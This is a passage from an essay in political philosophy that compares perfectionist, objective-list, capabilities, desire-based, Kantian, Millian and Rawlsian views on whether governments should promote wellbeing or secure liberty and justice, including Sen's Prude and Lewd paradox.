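Thomas Hurka revived Aristotle's approach in *Perfectionism* (1993), but looked for what is essential to human beings as living things rather than what is unique to them. He identified physical powers, the ability to form well-grounded beliefs, and the ability to form and carry out plans, and held that a life is better the more it develops them. On this view, a girl who never learns to read has missed something good, even if she doesn't mind.

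Glassen's objection applies to perfectionists too, because developing a capacity might make someone a more impressive human being without benefiting her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2021 Hurka revived Moore's doubt about whether "good for" means anything different from "good". If Moore was right, Hurka can answer the objection, because there is no separate question about what is good for her. But this answer is a problem for anyone who wants flourishing to be the aim of society, because a government that accepted it could say that educating the girl produces something good, but not that it benefits her in any further sense.

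Perfectionists have more trouble explaining why pain is bad. A toothache seems bad for a woman even if it doesn't stunt her capacities and she does the best work of her life that week. A society that aimed for the greatest total development might also neglect ordinary pupils to train a few brilliant ones.

Other philosophers list the goods without deriving them from a theory of human nature. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis named life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion, and held that each is self-evidently worth having. Fletcher has proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Both can say directly that a lack of friends is bad for a person. Fletcher can say the same about a lack of self-respect, and because his list includes pleasure, he can more easily explain why a toothache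 is bad. But only friendship appears on both lists, which raises the question of how to decide what belongs on them.

### Capabilities and the threshold

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we should judge how a society is doing by asking what each person in it is able to do and to be. He called something a person does or is, such as taking part in an election or being well nourished, a "functioning". A person's "capability" is the set of combinations of functionings that she could achieve. In an example of Sen's that Nussbaum (2011) repeats in *Creating Capabilities*, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could eat.

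Sen argued against comparing only people's incomes. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives his example of a man in a wheelchair, who needs more money than other people to move around as well as they do. Similarly, where families discourage girls from studying, teaching a girl to read usually costs more than teaching a boy. Equal spending would leave the man and the girl with fewer opportunities than others.

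People's opportunities depend on their abilities as well as their circumstances. Nussbaum calls developed abilities internal capabilities, and gives the example of Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had learned to sew, acquired political skills and lost her earlier fear. Internal capabilities, together with circumstances that allow a person to use them, make up combined capabilities. A state that teaches its citizens to debate and then arrests them for criticising ministers has provided only the internal capability. Similarly, women who have a legal right to vote but face violence if they leave the house do not have the capability to vote.

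Martha Nussbaum went further than Sen by naming ten capabilities that a just society must secure. Levine lists them in *introducing the Capabilities Approach* as life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason means being able to form and question one's own idea of a good life, and affiliation means being able to live with others and have their respect.

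She also held that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it brings every citizen up to a threshold level of all ten capabilities. People who need more help to reach that level should get more, and greater natural talent does not entitle anyone to a higher level, which answers the worry about neglecting ordinary pupils. Above all, Nussbaum denies that the ten can be measured on one scale. A utilitarian government could in principle make up for keeping women out of politics by building better hospitals, but in Nussbaum's view health above the threshold does not compensate for a shortfall in political freedom.

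This rule gives citizens strong protection but is less helpful to a government that cannot afford everything. Suppose a poor country can bring clean water to one province or schools to another, but not both this decade. Nussbaum would call the country unjust either way. She accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities, but she rejects the common scale that would let them calculate which shortfall is worse. Layard and De Neve's demand for a single aim is a stronger objection to her view than to that of a pluralist who publishes the weight she gives each good. A minister who followed Nussbaum could still decide by judgement, for example by helping the province where more children are dying, but he could not derive that choice from her list.

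Sen refused to draw up a definitive list of capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports his view that no list is complete, because people should always be free to revise it. Nussbaum replies that freedom is too vague a goal without a list. Some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful, and some restrict others, as a landlord's freedom to evict restricts his tenant's freedom to stay. She is right that a constitution has to name particular freedoms. But she also describes her list as open to revision, so her disagreement with Sen is more about who should write the first draft than about whether a list can be final.

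Nussbaum (2014) says that capabilities provide a space in which people can pursue flourishing as their own religious or secular beliefs describe it, so her list of ten is not a complete account of a good life. Clark still classes her with the objective list theorists. This is partly fair, because Nussbaum thinks people who lack these opportunities are badly off whether or not they complain. But on her view, a nun who has these opportunities and chooses not to use most of them need not be living badly.

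### Contentment in hardship

Sen and Nussbaum distrust reported happiness mainly because people get used to hardship. A person who has always been poor, or has always had to obey others, learns not to want what she cannot have, partly because constant longing would be unbearable. When a researcher asks how satisfied she is, she compares her life with what she expected and gives a fairly high score. A government that relies on such scores will see little wrong and spend its money elsewhere. Nussbaum calls such lowered wishes "adaptive preferences" and agrees with Sen that a government guided by them will favour the status quo.

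Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen attributed the difference to the widows' low expectations rather than to better health. He thought that women in their position had learned not to regard their ailments as worth reporting.

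The widows may have felt as ill as the men but been unwilling to say so. In that case the survey mismeasured their experience, and a hedonist can agree that it should have used better questions or a doctor. Or they may have adjusted so thoroughly that poor health no longer made them unhappy. Only this second possibility counts against hedonism, because a hedonist would then have to say that their illnesses were doing them little harm. Since the survey cannot show which explanation is right, it is weaker evidence about what makes a life good, though it does give governments a strong reason to check people's answers against medical records and school registers.

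Surveys that return to the same people every year show that adaptation varies greatly between hardships. In Germany, people whose husband or wife dies usually regain most of their earlier life satisfaction within several years, but Richard Lucas and colleagues found in 2004 that Germans who lost their jobs did not fully regain theirs, even after finding new work. In 2016 Conchita D'Ambrosio and two other economists found almost no adaptation to poverty. People's satisfaction fell when they became poor and stayed down while they remained poor. Layard and De Neve list mental pain, chronic physical pain, imprisonment, indignity and intolerable noise as other hardships that people find difficult or impossible to get used to.

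These findings count against any general claim that the poor are content. But such surveys measure changes, so they are most informative about people whose circumstances have changed. Unlike a German who falls into poverty, the girl who left school at ten has no better life to remember, and no researcher asked her how satisfied she was before her deprivation began. The German results therefore cannot show whether she has adapted, and Sen and Nussbaum worry most about people like her.

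Even where people do adapt, Layard and De Neve point out, the rich get used to their advantages too, so a rich person who loses some money will suffer less than one might expect. Suppose that taking £1,000 a year from a rich man at first lowers his life satisfaction by 0.02 of a point, while giving it to a poor woman raises hers by 0.10. If both then adapt by half, the figures become 0.01 and 0.05. The transfer still does five times as much good as harm, so the case for redistribution stands.

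This is a good answer to the claim that adaptation undermines redistribution, provided that rich and poor adapt to a similar extent. It is weaker when poverty competes with other problems for money. Suppose the same £1,000 could treat a man's chronic pain and raise his satisfaction by 0.06, with no adaptation afterwards. The poor woman's gain from the money is larger than his before adaptation, at 0.10, but falls to 0.05 after it, so the money should go to treating his pain. Layard and De Neve accept this result because they want governments to give priority to hardships that people cannot adapt to. Sen and Nussbaum would object that a deprivation then loses its claim on public money because its victims have learned to live with it.

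The reply also leaves open whether the contented woman's life is going badly. If she and the rich man both report a 7, she has no special claim under Layard and De Neve's sum, or under their prioritarian formula, which gives extra weight only to people with low wellbeing. And much of what she lacks is not money. If a government gave women like her schooling and equal rights, many might become less satisfied for a time because they would expect more, while their husbands would lose a privilege they enjoyed. Layard and De Neve could answer that freedom is very important to wellbeing and that people rarely adapt to indignity. They are probably right in most cases, and then both sides would recommend the reform. The two sides disagree about a society in which women really have adapted, because a government that aimed only at happiness would have much less reason to act there.

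### Why these goods?

Critics of objective lists say nothing explains why some things are on them and others are not. Fletcher answers that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists cannot explain why pleasure is good either, and Layard and De Neve call the value of feelings self-evident. This is a fair reply, but a hedonist asks people to accept one unexplained good, while Finnis asks them to accept seven. A longer list also gives philosophers more to disagree about. Reichlin names religion, play and virtue as items that some include and others leave out.

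Reichlin tries to supply the missing explanation. He proposes that every item on the list must be desirable, and that a thing is desirable if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it brings lasts.
- People who have it can come to see that it was benefiting them without their noticing.
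- People miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge fails the test because the satisfaction soon fades. Healthy people seldom think about their health, but it passes the test because they recognise its value when they fall ill.

Much of this concerns satisfaction and distress, so a hedonist will suspect that the conditions simply pick out reliable sources of happiness. Reichlin answers that friendship improves a life even when it means sharing a friend's grief, so its value does not vary with the pleasure it brings. But the hedonist can reply that, over a lifetime, friendships that include some grief still bring more pleasure than loneliness. Reichlin's conditions are a sensible way to choose the items, but they do not show that something other than happiness makes those items good. Reichlin also suspects that pleasure itself fails these conditions because it seldom brings lasting satisfaction,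 yet it is hard to believe that an enjoyable afternoon is not good in itself for the person enjoying it.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a man has read widely, has loyal friends and has achieved a good deal, but none of it means anything to him. An objective list theorist seems committed to saying that his life is going well. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, because they think something can benefit a person only if it appeals to him in some way, or would if he were well informed.

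One solution is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge and friendship benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. On this theory, the indifferent man's friends and books do him no good until he starts to care about them. The girl who left school at ten was still deprived of something good for her if she would have enjoyed an education, even though she does not want one now. The drawback is that if the theory requires enjoyment, a good cannot benefit someone who never responds to it.

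Reichlin prefers a list that does not depend on people's attitudes. He thinks most reasonable people come to value these goods once they have experienced them, as a shy person may discover that he likes having friends. He accepts that a few never will, and that the list theorist must say they are mistaken.

People's judgement of something is better evidence if they have tried it. But this evidence has the same weakness as Mill's appeal to people who know both kinds of pleasure, because experience changes what people value. Education teaches people to value education, just as a strict convent may teach its novices to value obedience. Anyone who uses later approval as a test therefore needs to check how people came to approve, and in particular whether they could have left or heard opposing arguments.

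### Whose list?

Philosophers' lists of objective goods may also reflect the societies they live in. Aristotle thought that free males were born with the potential for full virtue, a view of human nature that closely matched the privileges they held in his city. Modern professors who list autonomy and achievement may likewise be describing the values of their own profession.

Reichlin replies that the lists overlap heavily, and that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them. His own list has six items, most of which have a counterpart among Nussbaum's ten.

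| Reichlin | Nearest items in Nussbaum |
|---|---|
| Friendship and other affective relationships | Affiliation; emotions |
| Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Aesthetic experience | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Autonomy or freedom | Practical reason; control over one's environment |
| Health | Bodily health |
| Achievement | No separate item |
| No separate item | Life; bodily integrity; other species; play |

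Nussbaum and Reichlin both list health, close relationships, the use of the mind and some control over one's own life. Much of the remaining difference between their lists comes from their purposes. Nussbaum includes bodily integrity because she is listing what governments must protect, and assault is among the first things a government should prevent. Since Reichlin is describing good lives, he also includes achievements, such as writing a successful novel, that no government can guarantee.

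This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both writers are Western academics who have read the same books. Reichlin also exaggerates in saying that knowledge is on every list, since Fletcher's omits it. And the goods they share have broad names, so two people can both value "affiliation" while one thinks it requires obedience to parents and the other thinks it requires freedom to choose a husband.

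Nussbaum accepts that her list is broad and treats this as an advantage, because each society can specify the ten items in its own way. She also thinks people in every culture ask what they are able to do and to be. As a model, she prefers India's constitution, which states rights as things citizens shall have, to American wording that mainly restrains the state. Her strongest answer concerns women. Those who speak for a culture are often the people it treats best, so respecting its values can mean respecting the wishes of its most powerful members. A father who says that girls in his village do not want schooling, for example, is not impartial. This argument shows that leaving the matter to local custom also favours somebody's list, though it does not prove that her ten items are correct.

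### A state with a list

Clark thinks many people confuse knowledge with authority when they fear that a government which believed it knew what was good for its citizens would force it on them. A financial adviser may understand a man's pension far better than he does, but the man still has the right to manage it. If the list of goods includes autonomy, the state also has a reason to hold back, because taking over someone's decisions would itself damage her life.

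As a further safeguard, Nussbaum makes opportunities the goal. She sees a huge moral difference between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability to be healthy. A government that promoted capabilities would provide clinics and honest information but let adults smoke. She and Sen disagree with Richard Arneson, who thinks the state may use its power to make people live healthily. She makes exceptions for children and for dignity. The state may require children to attend school so that they have real choices as adults. It may not offer citizens the option of accepting humiliation in return for a small payment, and even a voluntary slavery contract should have no force.

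The safeguard works best for choices that people can reverse. A woman who skips this year's election can vote in the next one. But a man who becomes addicted to heroin may lose his health, his job and much of his power to choose, so a state that cares about his future capabilities has a reason to stop him from taking the drug. Nussbaum regards hard drugs and the sale of organs as matters of reasonable disagreement. She also notes that people can lose an ability if they never get to use it, which gives a government some reason to care about what people do as well as what they could do.

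Opportunities are also difficult to measure. A researcher who finds that few women vote in a district cannot tell whether they freely choose not to or whether their husbands keep them at home. Nussbaum admits that researchers usually have to infer what people can do from what they do. An official under pressure to show results might then try to raise turnout instead of making sure that women are free to choose whether to vote.

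Levine objects that Nussbaum makes the state ultimately responsible for all this, when families, churches and voluntary groups also give people the chance to play or to form friendships. Nussbaum has a good reason to involve the state, since women often lose their opportunities within the family. But even a government that only offers opportunities has to decide which ones to pay for. A citizen who thinks universities corrupt the young must still help to fund them. Supporters of state neutrality, who think a government should not favour one view of the good life over another, would say that he has a legitimate complaint.

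## The case for putting choice, rights and justice first

Many liberals would side with a citizen who has to pay for universities he thinks corrupt the young. They think a society should secure fair terms on which people can pursue their own ends, rather than adopt a single end, such as happiness or flourishing, for everyone. Economists reached a similar view by a different route, treating what people want as the measure of what is good for them.

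### Getting what one wants

In 1920 the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou still thought, as Bentham had, that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he used money, though he accepted that it measured feelings only indirectly, through people's desires. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes how later economists came to define welfare in terms of desires rather than feelings. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her.

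This view suits a government that does not want to judge its citizens' lives. An official who accepts it can help a monk and a surfer get what they want without deciding which of them lives better. In practice, she will usually estimate desires by what people would pay, so wealth distorts the estimate. If a rich man would pay £100 to keep a playground off his street, and three mothers could spare £20 each to have it, his wish outweighs theirs by £100 to £60, even though they may care far more.

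Better measurement might correct for wealth, but people also want things that harm them. Heathwood gives the example of a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what a person would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. Heathwood thinks they don't need this restriction. In his view, the pie is good for the man in itself, because he wants it, but bad for him overall, because eating it will frustrate many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This works well for the pie, but an official who relied on it would have to forecast each citizen's future desires.

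The appeal to informed desires creates other problems. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with an untrained palate, would not benefit him. Some philosophers therefore ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual, uninformed self. But the informed version might despise her actual self and wish her ill. Requiring the informed version to want what is good for her would make the theory circular, because the theory is meant to explain what is good for her. Information may also fail to remove a foolish desire. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and such a man might learn everything about the alternatives and still prefer counting grass.

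Basing policy on what citizens would want if they were better informed raises a further problem. Nobody can consult these hypothetical citizens, so officials have to rely on their own opinions about what they would want. The theory then loses much of its appeal to people who did not want officials to judge how they live.

Some desires concern things too remote to affect the person who has them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that require the person's existence, but this excludes a fan's passionate wish for her team to win. Heathwood has suggested counting a desire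 only if the person becomes aware that it is satisfied. Some philosophers reject this view because it implies that a husband's affair does not harm his wife if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she experiences.

The problem would be more dangerous for a legislature that counted every desire. If people in one city wanted those in another to give up their religion, the legislature would have to weigh that desire against the believers' desire to keep it. Heathwood's requirement that people be aware that their desires are satisfied would not help, since people in the first city could easily find out whether the believers had given up their religion.

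Parfit also imagined offering someone an ample supply of an addictive drug that would make her wake each morning intensely wanting another dose. She could always satisfy the desire at once, so a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the offer would benefit her. Parfit thought few people would accept, and he concluded that the desires that matter are those about one's life as a whole. Governments could likewise be tempted to raise the total of satisfied desires by teaching people to want whatever is cheap to supply.

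A liberal can avoid most of these puzzles by giving up the claim that desires determine what is good for people. She can accept that the pie would harm the man and still think that, once someone has told him about the cherries, the choice to eat it is his. On this view, other people owe it to him to respect his choice, whether or not doing so makes his life go better.

### Kant on paternal government

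In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant described a ruler who cares for his people as a father cares for young children, and decides how they should be happy. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". The subjects might live comfortably, but they would have no rights, because everything they enjoyed would depend on the ruler's judgement and kindness. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* distinguishes this from Kant's other use of the word, for a state in which the same person makes and carries out the laws. A country with a separate parliament and executive could therefore still be despotic in the paternal sense.

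Kant thought law should secure freedom rather than happiness. Each person may seek happiness in whatever way she sees fit, as long as she leaves everyone else the same freedom. He had two main reasons why happiness could not be the basis of law. First, people disagree about what happiness is, and their ideas of it change, so it cannot supply a fixed principle. Second, a legislator who aims at happiness has to wait for experience to show whether a law works, while one who aims at justice can test a law in advance.

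Kant's test for a law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. He thought they could not agree to make one class hereditary rulers, or to a war tax that fell on some landowners and spared others of the same class. But they could agree to a heavy tax that fell on everyone in proportion, even if they thought the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. Kant allowed governments to take measures to increase prosperity, such as restricting imports, as a means of keeping the state strong enough to protect everyone's rights.

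The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because people who disagree about happiness mostly agree that they want to be free of pain, and a government can build clinics without a theory of the good life. Modern utilitarians can also ask citizens how satisfied they are by their own standards. Kant's point about dependence is harder to answer. A woman who can use a clinic only because a kind minister wants her to be happy has no claim to it if he changes his mind. Utilitarians can give her a legal right to treatment, but they have reason to keep that right only while it promotes happiness.

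Kant's test by itself also rules out very little, because a whole people could agree to many oppressive laws that treat everyone alike, including a ban on alcohol. Some of his other conclusions look more like the customs of his time than requirements of reason. He excluded women from voting without argument, and excluded servants, shop assistants and labourers on the grounds that they lived by letting others make use of them. He also forbade all forcible resistance, even to a tyrant, and allowed subjects only to publish their complaints. A theory of rights can therefore reflect its author's society as much as a list of objective goods can.

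### Mill's defence of liberty

Mill defended a similar freedom on utilitarian grounds. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He thought that people usually understand their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about them. He also thought that choosing for oneself strengthens judgement, and that societies discover better ways of living when they let people experiment.

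Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, an officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a risk and there is time to explain it, the officer should do so and let the man decide. This relies only modestly on informed desires, because the officer supplies a missing fact without trying to change the man's aims.

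These are good reasons for a strong presumption against interference, but Mill called his principle absolute. A presumption should give way when the evidence is good enough. If researchers established that a ban on cigarettes would make smokers happier over their lives and nobody less happy, a utilitarian would have reason to support the ban, but Mill's principle would still forbid it.

Mill could reduce this strain in two ways. First, he said he meant utility "in the largest sense", based on the permanent interests of human beings as creatures who can progress. If running one's own life is one of those interests, a ban might harm smokers more than it helped them. But this makes happiness much broader than pleasure, as his treatment of virtue did. Second, he could say that officials who are allowed to interfere whenever they feel certain will feel certain too often, so a strict rule against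 interference produces more happiness than case-by-case judgement.

The second reply gives a legislature a sound reason to bind itself, but that reason depends on how badly officials judge. Mill accepted this when he excluded children and what he called backward societies from his principle of liberty. He thought despotism was legitimate in such societies if it improved the people. Readers who find the exclusion of those societies shocking probably believe that people have a right to freedom whether or not it helps them progress.

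### Rawls on fair terms

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to justify such a right without making it depend on general happiness. He held that justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. A person can sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. But when a government accepts one person's pain to relieve another's, the person in pain may get nothing in return.

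In "Justice as Fairness", the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls looks for fair principles by asking what free and rational people concerned with their own interests would accept in an initial position of equality. He imagines them behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. The first principle has priority, so a reasonably prosperous society may not give up basic liberties in return for more wealth.

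People behind the veil do not know what they would consider a happy life, so they cannot bargain for one. Rawls has them bargain over "primary goods", which are useful whatever else people want. These are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. A government that followed Rawls would compare people's shares of these goods, not their satisfaction. A man who is miserable without fine wine would have no claim to more money than a man who is content with beer, because Rawls held people responsible for their tastes. Refusing extra money seems right when the need comes from an expensive taste but wrong when it comes from a disability, which is why Sen preferred to compare capabilities.

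Rawls also gave what is right priority over what is good, meaning that principles of justice limit in advance which satisfactions have any value. A utilitarian has to count the pleasure a bigot takes in humiliating others, even if she expects the victims' suffering to outweigh it. Rawls gave that pleasure no weight, because nobody can have it without treating others unjustly.

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to reach a utilitarian conclusion, arguing that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the society with the highest average wellbeing. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning such chances, and that nobody could promise in good faith to live with the result if it might be slavery. Layard and De Neve also recommend imagining oneself behind a veil, but to decide how much extra weight to give the unhappy. The veil therefore establishes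 that rights come first only with further assumptions about risk and about what people are bargaining for.

### Omelas and the footbridge

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep in a filthy locked room. They all know about the child, and that a single act of kindness to the child would destroy the city's happiness. Most learn to accept the arrangement, but a few leave and never come back.

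This arrangement is easy to defend if we judge it by total wellbeing. Suppose Omelas has 100,000 citizens whose wellbeing is 9 out of 10 and one child whose wellbeing is 0. If freeing the child lowered each citizen's wellbeing by only a thousandth of a point, the citizens would lose 100 points in total, while the child could gain at most 10. Taking the square root of each person's score before adding gives more weight to the worst off, but the citizens would still lose about 17 points and the child would gain at most about 3.

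Layard and De Neve reply to a similar case, in which a bystander can save five people on a railway line by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. They ask how millions of people would feel about their own lives if such acts became acceptable, and conclude that a happy society needs rules against them. They think utilitarians should choose the best general rules and also decide when to break one, for example by lying to protect a Jew hiding from the Nazis. They want many of these rules to become legal rights, especially for minorities. But they regard such rights as laws that people make to promote welfare, and the only natural right they recognise is that each person's feelings count equally.

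This works fairly well for the footbridge, because people would be afraid of a society that permitted such killings. It does not help the child in Omelas. The city already has a settled public rule that the child must stay locked up, and if the citizens are confident that no other child will suffer the same fate, they have nothing to fear from it. A utilitarian can answer that no real city works like this, and that people's moral reactions may be unreliable in such strange cases. Both points are reasonable, but real majorities have often gained from keeping a minority in servitude, and a legislator needs to know whether a large enough gain could ever justify it.

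Even when the utilitarian reaches the right verdict, his explanation seems to leave out the main point. The obvious objection to pushing the man is what it does to him, rather than how it makes everyone else feel. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls made the general complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Robert Nozick took this idea further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights are "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. A sheriff who treated rights this way would refuse to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five people, even if framing him would reduce the total number of rights violations. Nozick reasoned that there are only separate people, each with one life, and no larger social being that benefits when one person suffers for others, so framing the man uses him for the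 sake of the rest.

Nozick's view forbids violating one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations, which may seem irrational for a view that cares so much about rights. His defenders can reply that respecting people is different from producing as much respect as possible. Someone who takes promises seriously, for example, need not break her own to make two other people keep theirs. This reply is plausible when the numbers are small, but hard to accept if a million lives depend on one violation. Nozick left open whether rights hold in a catastrophe.

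His constraints also protect property very strongly. He thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, so he rejected the redistribution that Rawls's second principle requires. Many courts take a middle position and treat rights as weighty but not absolute. The French Constitutional Council did so when it struck down the social media ban as disproportionate. Under that approach, a narrower restriction could still be lawful, and evidence about how much good it would do would be relevant.

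### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his version of the principle, one option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. For a desire theorist, everyone preferring an option is close to everyone being better off with it.

Sen's example involves two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it.

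| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The contradiction follows in three steps:

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal society should leave it to Prude. He would rather not, so "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads".
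2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the society should leave it to Lewd. He would like to, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" is better.

The ranking is now circular. Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it, which ranks above Lewd reading it. Whichever option the society chooses, one of its principles ranks another option higher.

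The problem does not depend on this example. Sen assumed only that a society must be able to choose whatever its members prefer, that it must respect unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle), and that at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options. Suppose Ann has the final say between *w* and *x*, and Bob between *y* and *z*. Ann ranks the options *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Bob ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Ann's preference therefore puts *w* above *x*, and Bob's puts *y* above *z*. If everyone else shares the two preferences on which Ann and Bob agree, the Pareto principle puts *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. The society's ranking is again circular, running from *w* to *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *w*.

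A society therefore cannot always both follow the Pareto principle and let people decide their private affairs. Welfarists usually accept the principle, which depends on how people rank the outcomes, not on whose private life is at stake. Hedonists face the same conflict if people's feelings match their preferences, so that Prude would suffer more from the thought of Lewd's enjoyment than from reading the book himself. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later extended the conflict with the Pareto principle well beyond personal liberty.

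One solution is to give less weight to meddlesome preferences. Sen suggested that a person who respects liberty might not want his preferences about other people's private lives to count. If Prude takes this view, the unanimous preference in the third step no longer counts, and Lewd gets to read the book. This seems the right result, but it means giving up the Pareto principle in such cases, since both men would still prefer that Prude read it.

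Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude could instead agree to read it himself in return for Lewd's promise not to. Liberals normally let people make such bargains. But to enforce this one, somebody would have to check that Prude reads the book and that Lewd never opens it, which would intrude on both men's privacy.

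Nozick thought that each person's exercise of his rights fixes some features of the world, and that society may choose only among what remains. Rights on this view do not rank outcomes, so no circle arises. But if both men do as they like, Prude refuses the book and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer the reverse. Nozick's solution therefore still violates the Pareto principle. A follower of Mill could make this easier to accept by applying the Pareto principle only to the choice between whole systems of rights. Everyone may do better under a system that lets people choose their own books, even if it sometimes produces a result that nobody likes.

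Later work has extended the result to other ideas of freedom. Philip Pettit and other republicans hold that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) argues that freedom in this sense leads to a version of the same conflict. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can also persist when people understand the same events differently, as Prude and Lewd might if one saw the book as corrupting and the other as educational.

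Most private choices don't cause this problem, because people care more about what they read themselves than about what their neighbours read. But some people care a great deal about how others live, and their feelings affect happiness surveys. If a town became less satisfied when a gay couple moved in, an official who considered only total satisfaction would have to count that as a reason against the move.

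### Freedom and happiness policy

In *Happiness and Politics*, Landes (2013) disputes a common argument for governments promoting happiness, that because it matters greatly in each person's life, it should matter greatly to the state. Few questions matter more to people than the meaning of life, but it does not follow that the state should promote one answer. This comparison shows that importance alone is not enough to justify state promotion. It does not show that the state should treat happiness the same way, since health also matters to everyone and few people object to public hospitals.

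The philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt argues that happiness is more controversial than health because most ethical traditions value happiness only on certain conditions. Kantians, for example, do not think it good that a murderer lives contentedly, and Aristotelians value pleasure when it comes from worthy activities. A government that promotes happiness without conditions therefore takes the utilitarians' side in a dispute, even though nearly everyone says that happiness is good. This matters little for a policy such as treating depression, which people in most traditions would welcome, but more for one that would make people happier by keeping bad news from them.

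Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed a way around disputes over what wellbeing is in *Well-Being Policy* (2015). They argue that respect for persons forbids officials from assuming any theory of wellbeing, so policy should promote whatever its intended beneficiaries regard as good for them. That may be pleasure for one person and excellence for another.

Haybron and Tiberius want policy to serve people's values, not all their preferences. A smoker may crave a cigarette but care much more about living to see her grandchildren, so a programme that helps her quit would serve her values. Their proposal also excludes the wish in Parfit's example that a stranger recover, unless the person who has the wish regards the recovery as part of his own good. The proposal is less helpful when citizens' values conflict, as they can over noise at night, because a town can have only one policy. It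 also does little for a woman who has learned to value obedience because nobody offered her anything else, which was Nussbaum's worry about adaptive preferences.

Landes thinks supporters of happiness policy face a dilemma. If they ask the state to promote a particular idea of flourishing, they override citizens who disagree with it. If they ask the state only to provide the means for people to be happy in their own ways, their recommendations end up much the same as those of theories of justice. He is probably right about the general aim, but research on happiness could still improve the details. For example, it could help a city decide whether to spend its next million pounds on reducing noise or loneliness, a choice that Rawls's list of primary goods does not settle.

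Layard and De Neve think freedom and happiness conflict much less than critics suppose. They cite evidence that freedom is very important for wellbeing, and infer that a government aiming at wellbeing would be careful not to interfere too much. Wherever possible, it would offer opportunities that people can take or leave. It would also offer help with private problems such as mental illness and family breakdown, because these cause so much misery.

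Layard and De Neve may be right, but on their account the value of freedom depends on what the surveys find. Suppose a government assigns school-leavers to jobs by aptitude test. Lower unemployment raises their average life satisfaction by 0.5 of a point and the loss of choice lowers it by 0.3, so on this account the scheme is a net gain. If later generations get used to it, the loss may shrink to 0.1, and the case for the scheme becomes stronger because people miss their freedom less. A liberal would say that young people still have a claim to choose their own work. Kant wanted a test of laws that did not rely on experience, partly so that such claims would not depend on how happy people turned out to be.

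Ignoring the evidence completely would also be a mistake. If some freedom made most people wretched generation after generation, a legislature would have a reason to reconsider it. A liberal can accept this without making happiness the only aim. As a pluralist about value, she might let the state restrict a minor freedom for a large and well-established gain in happiness, but refuse to give up freedom of conscience for any ordinary gain.

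### Whether a state can be neutral

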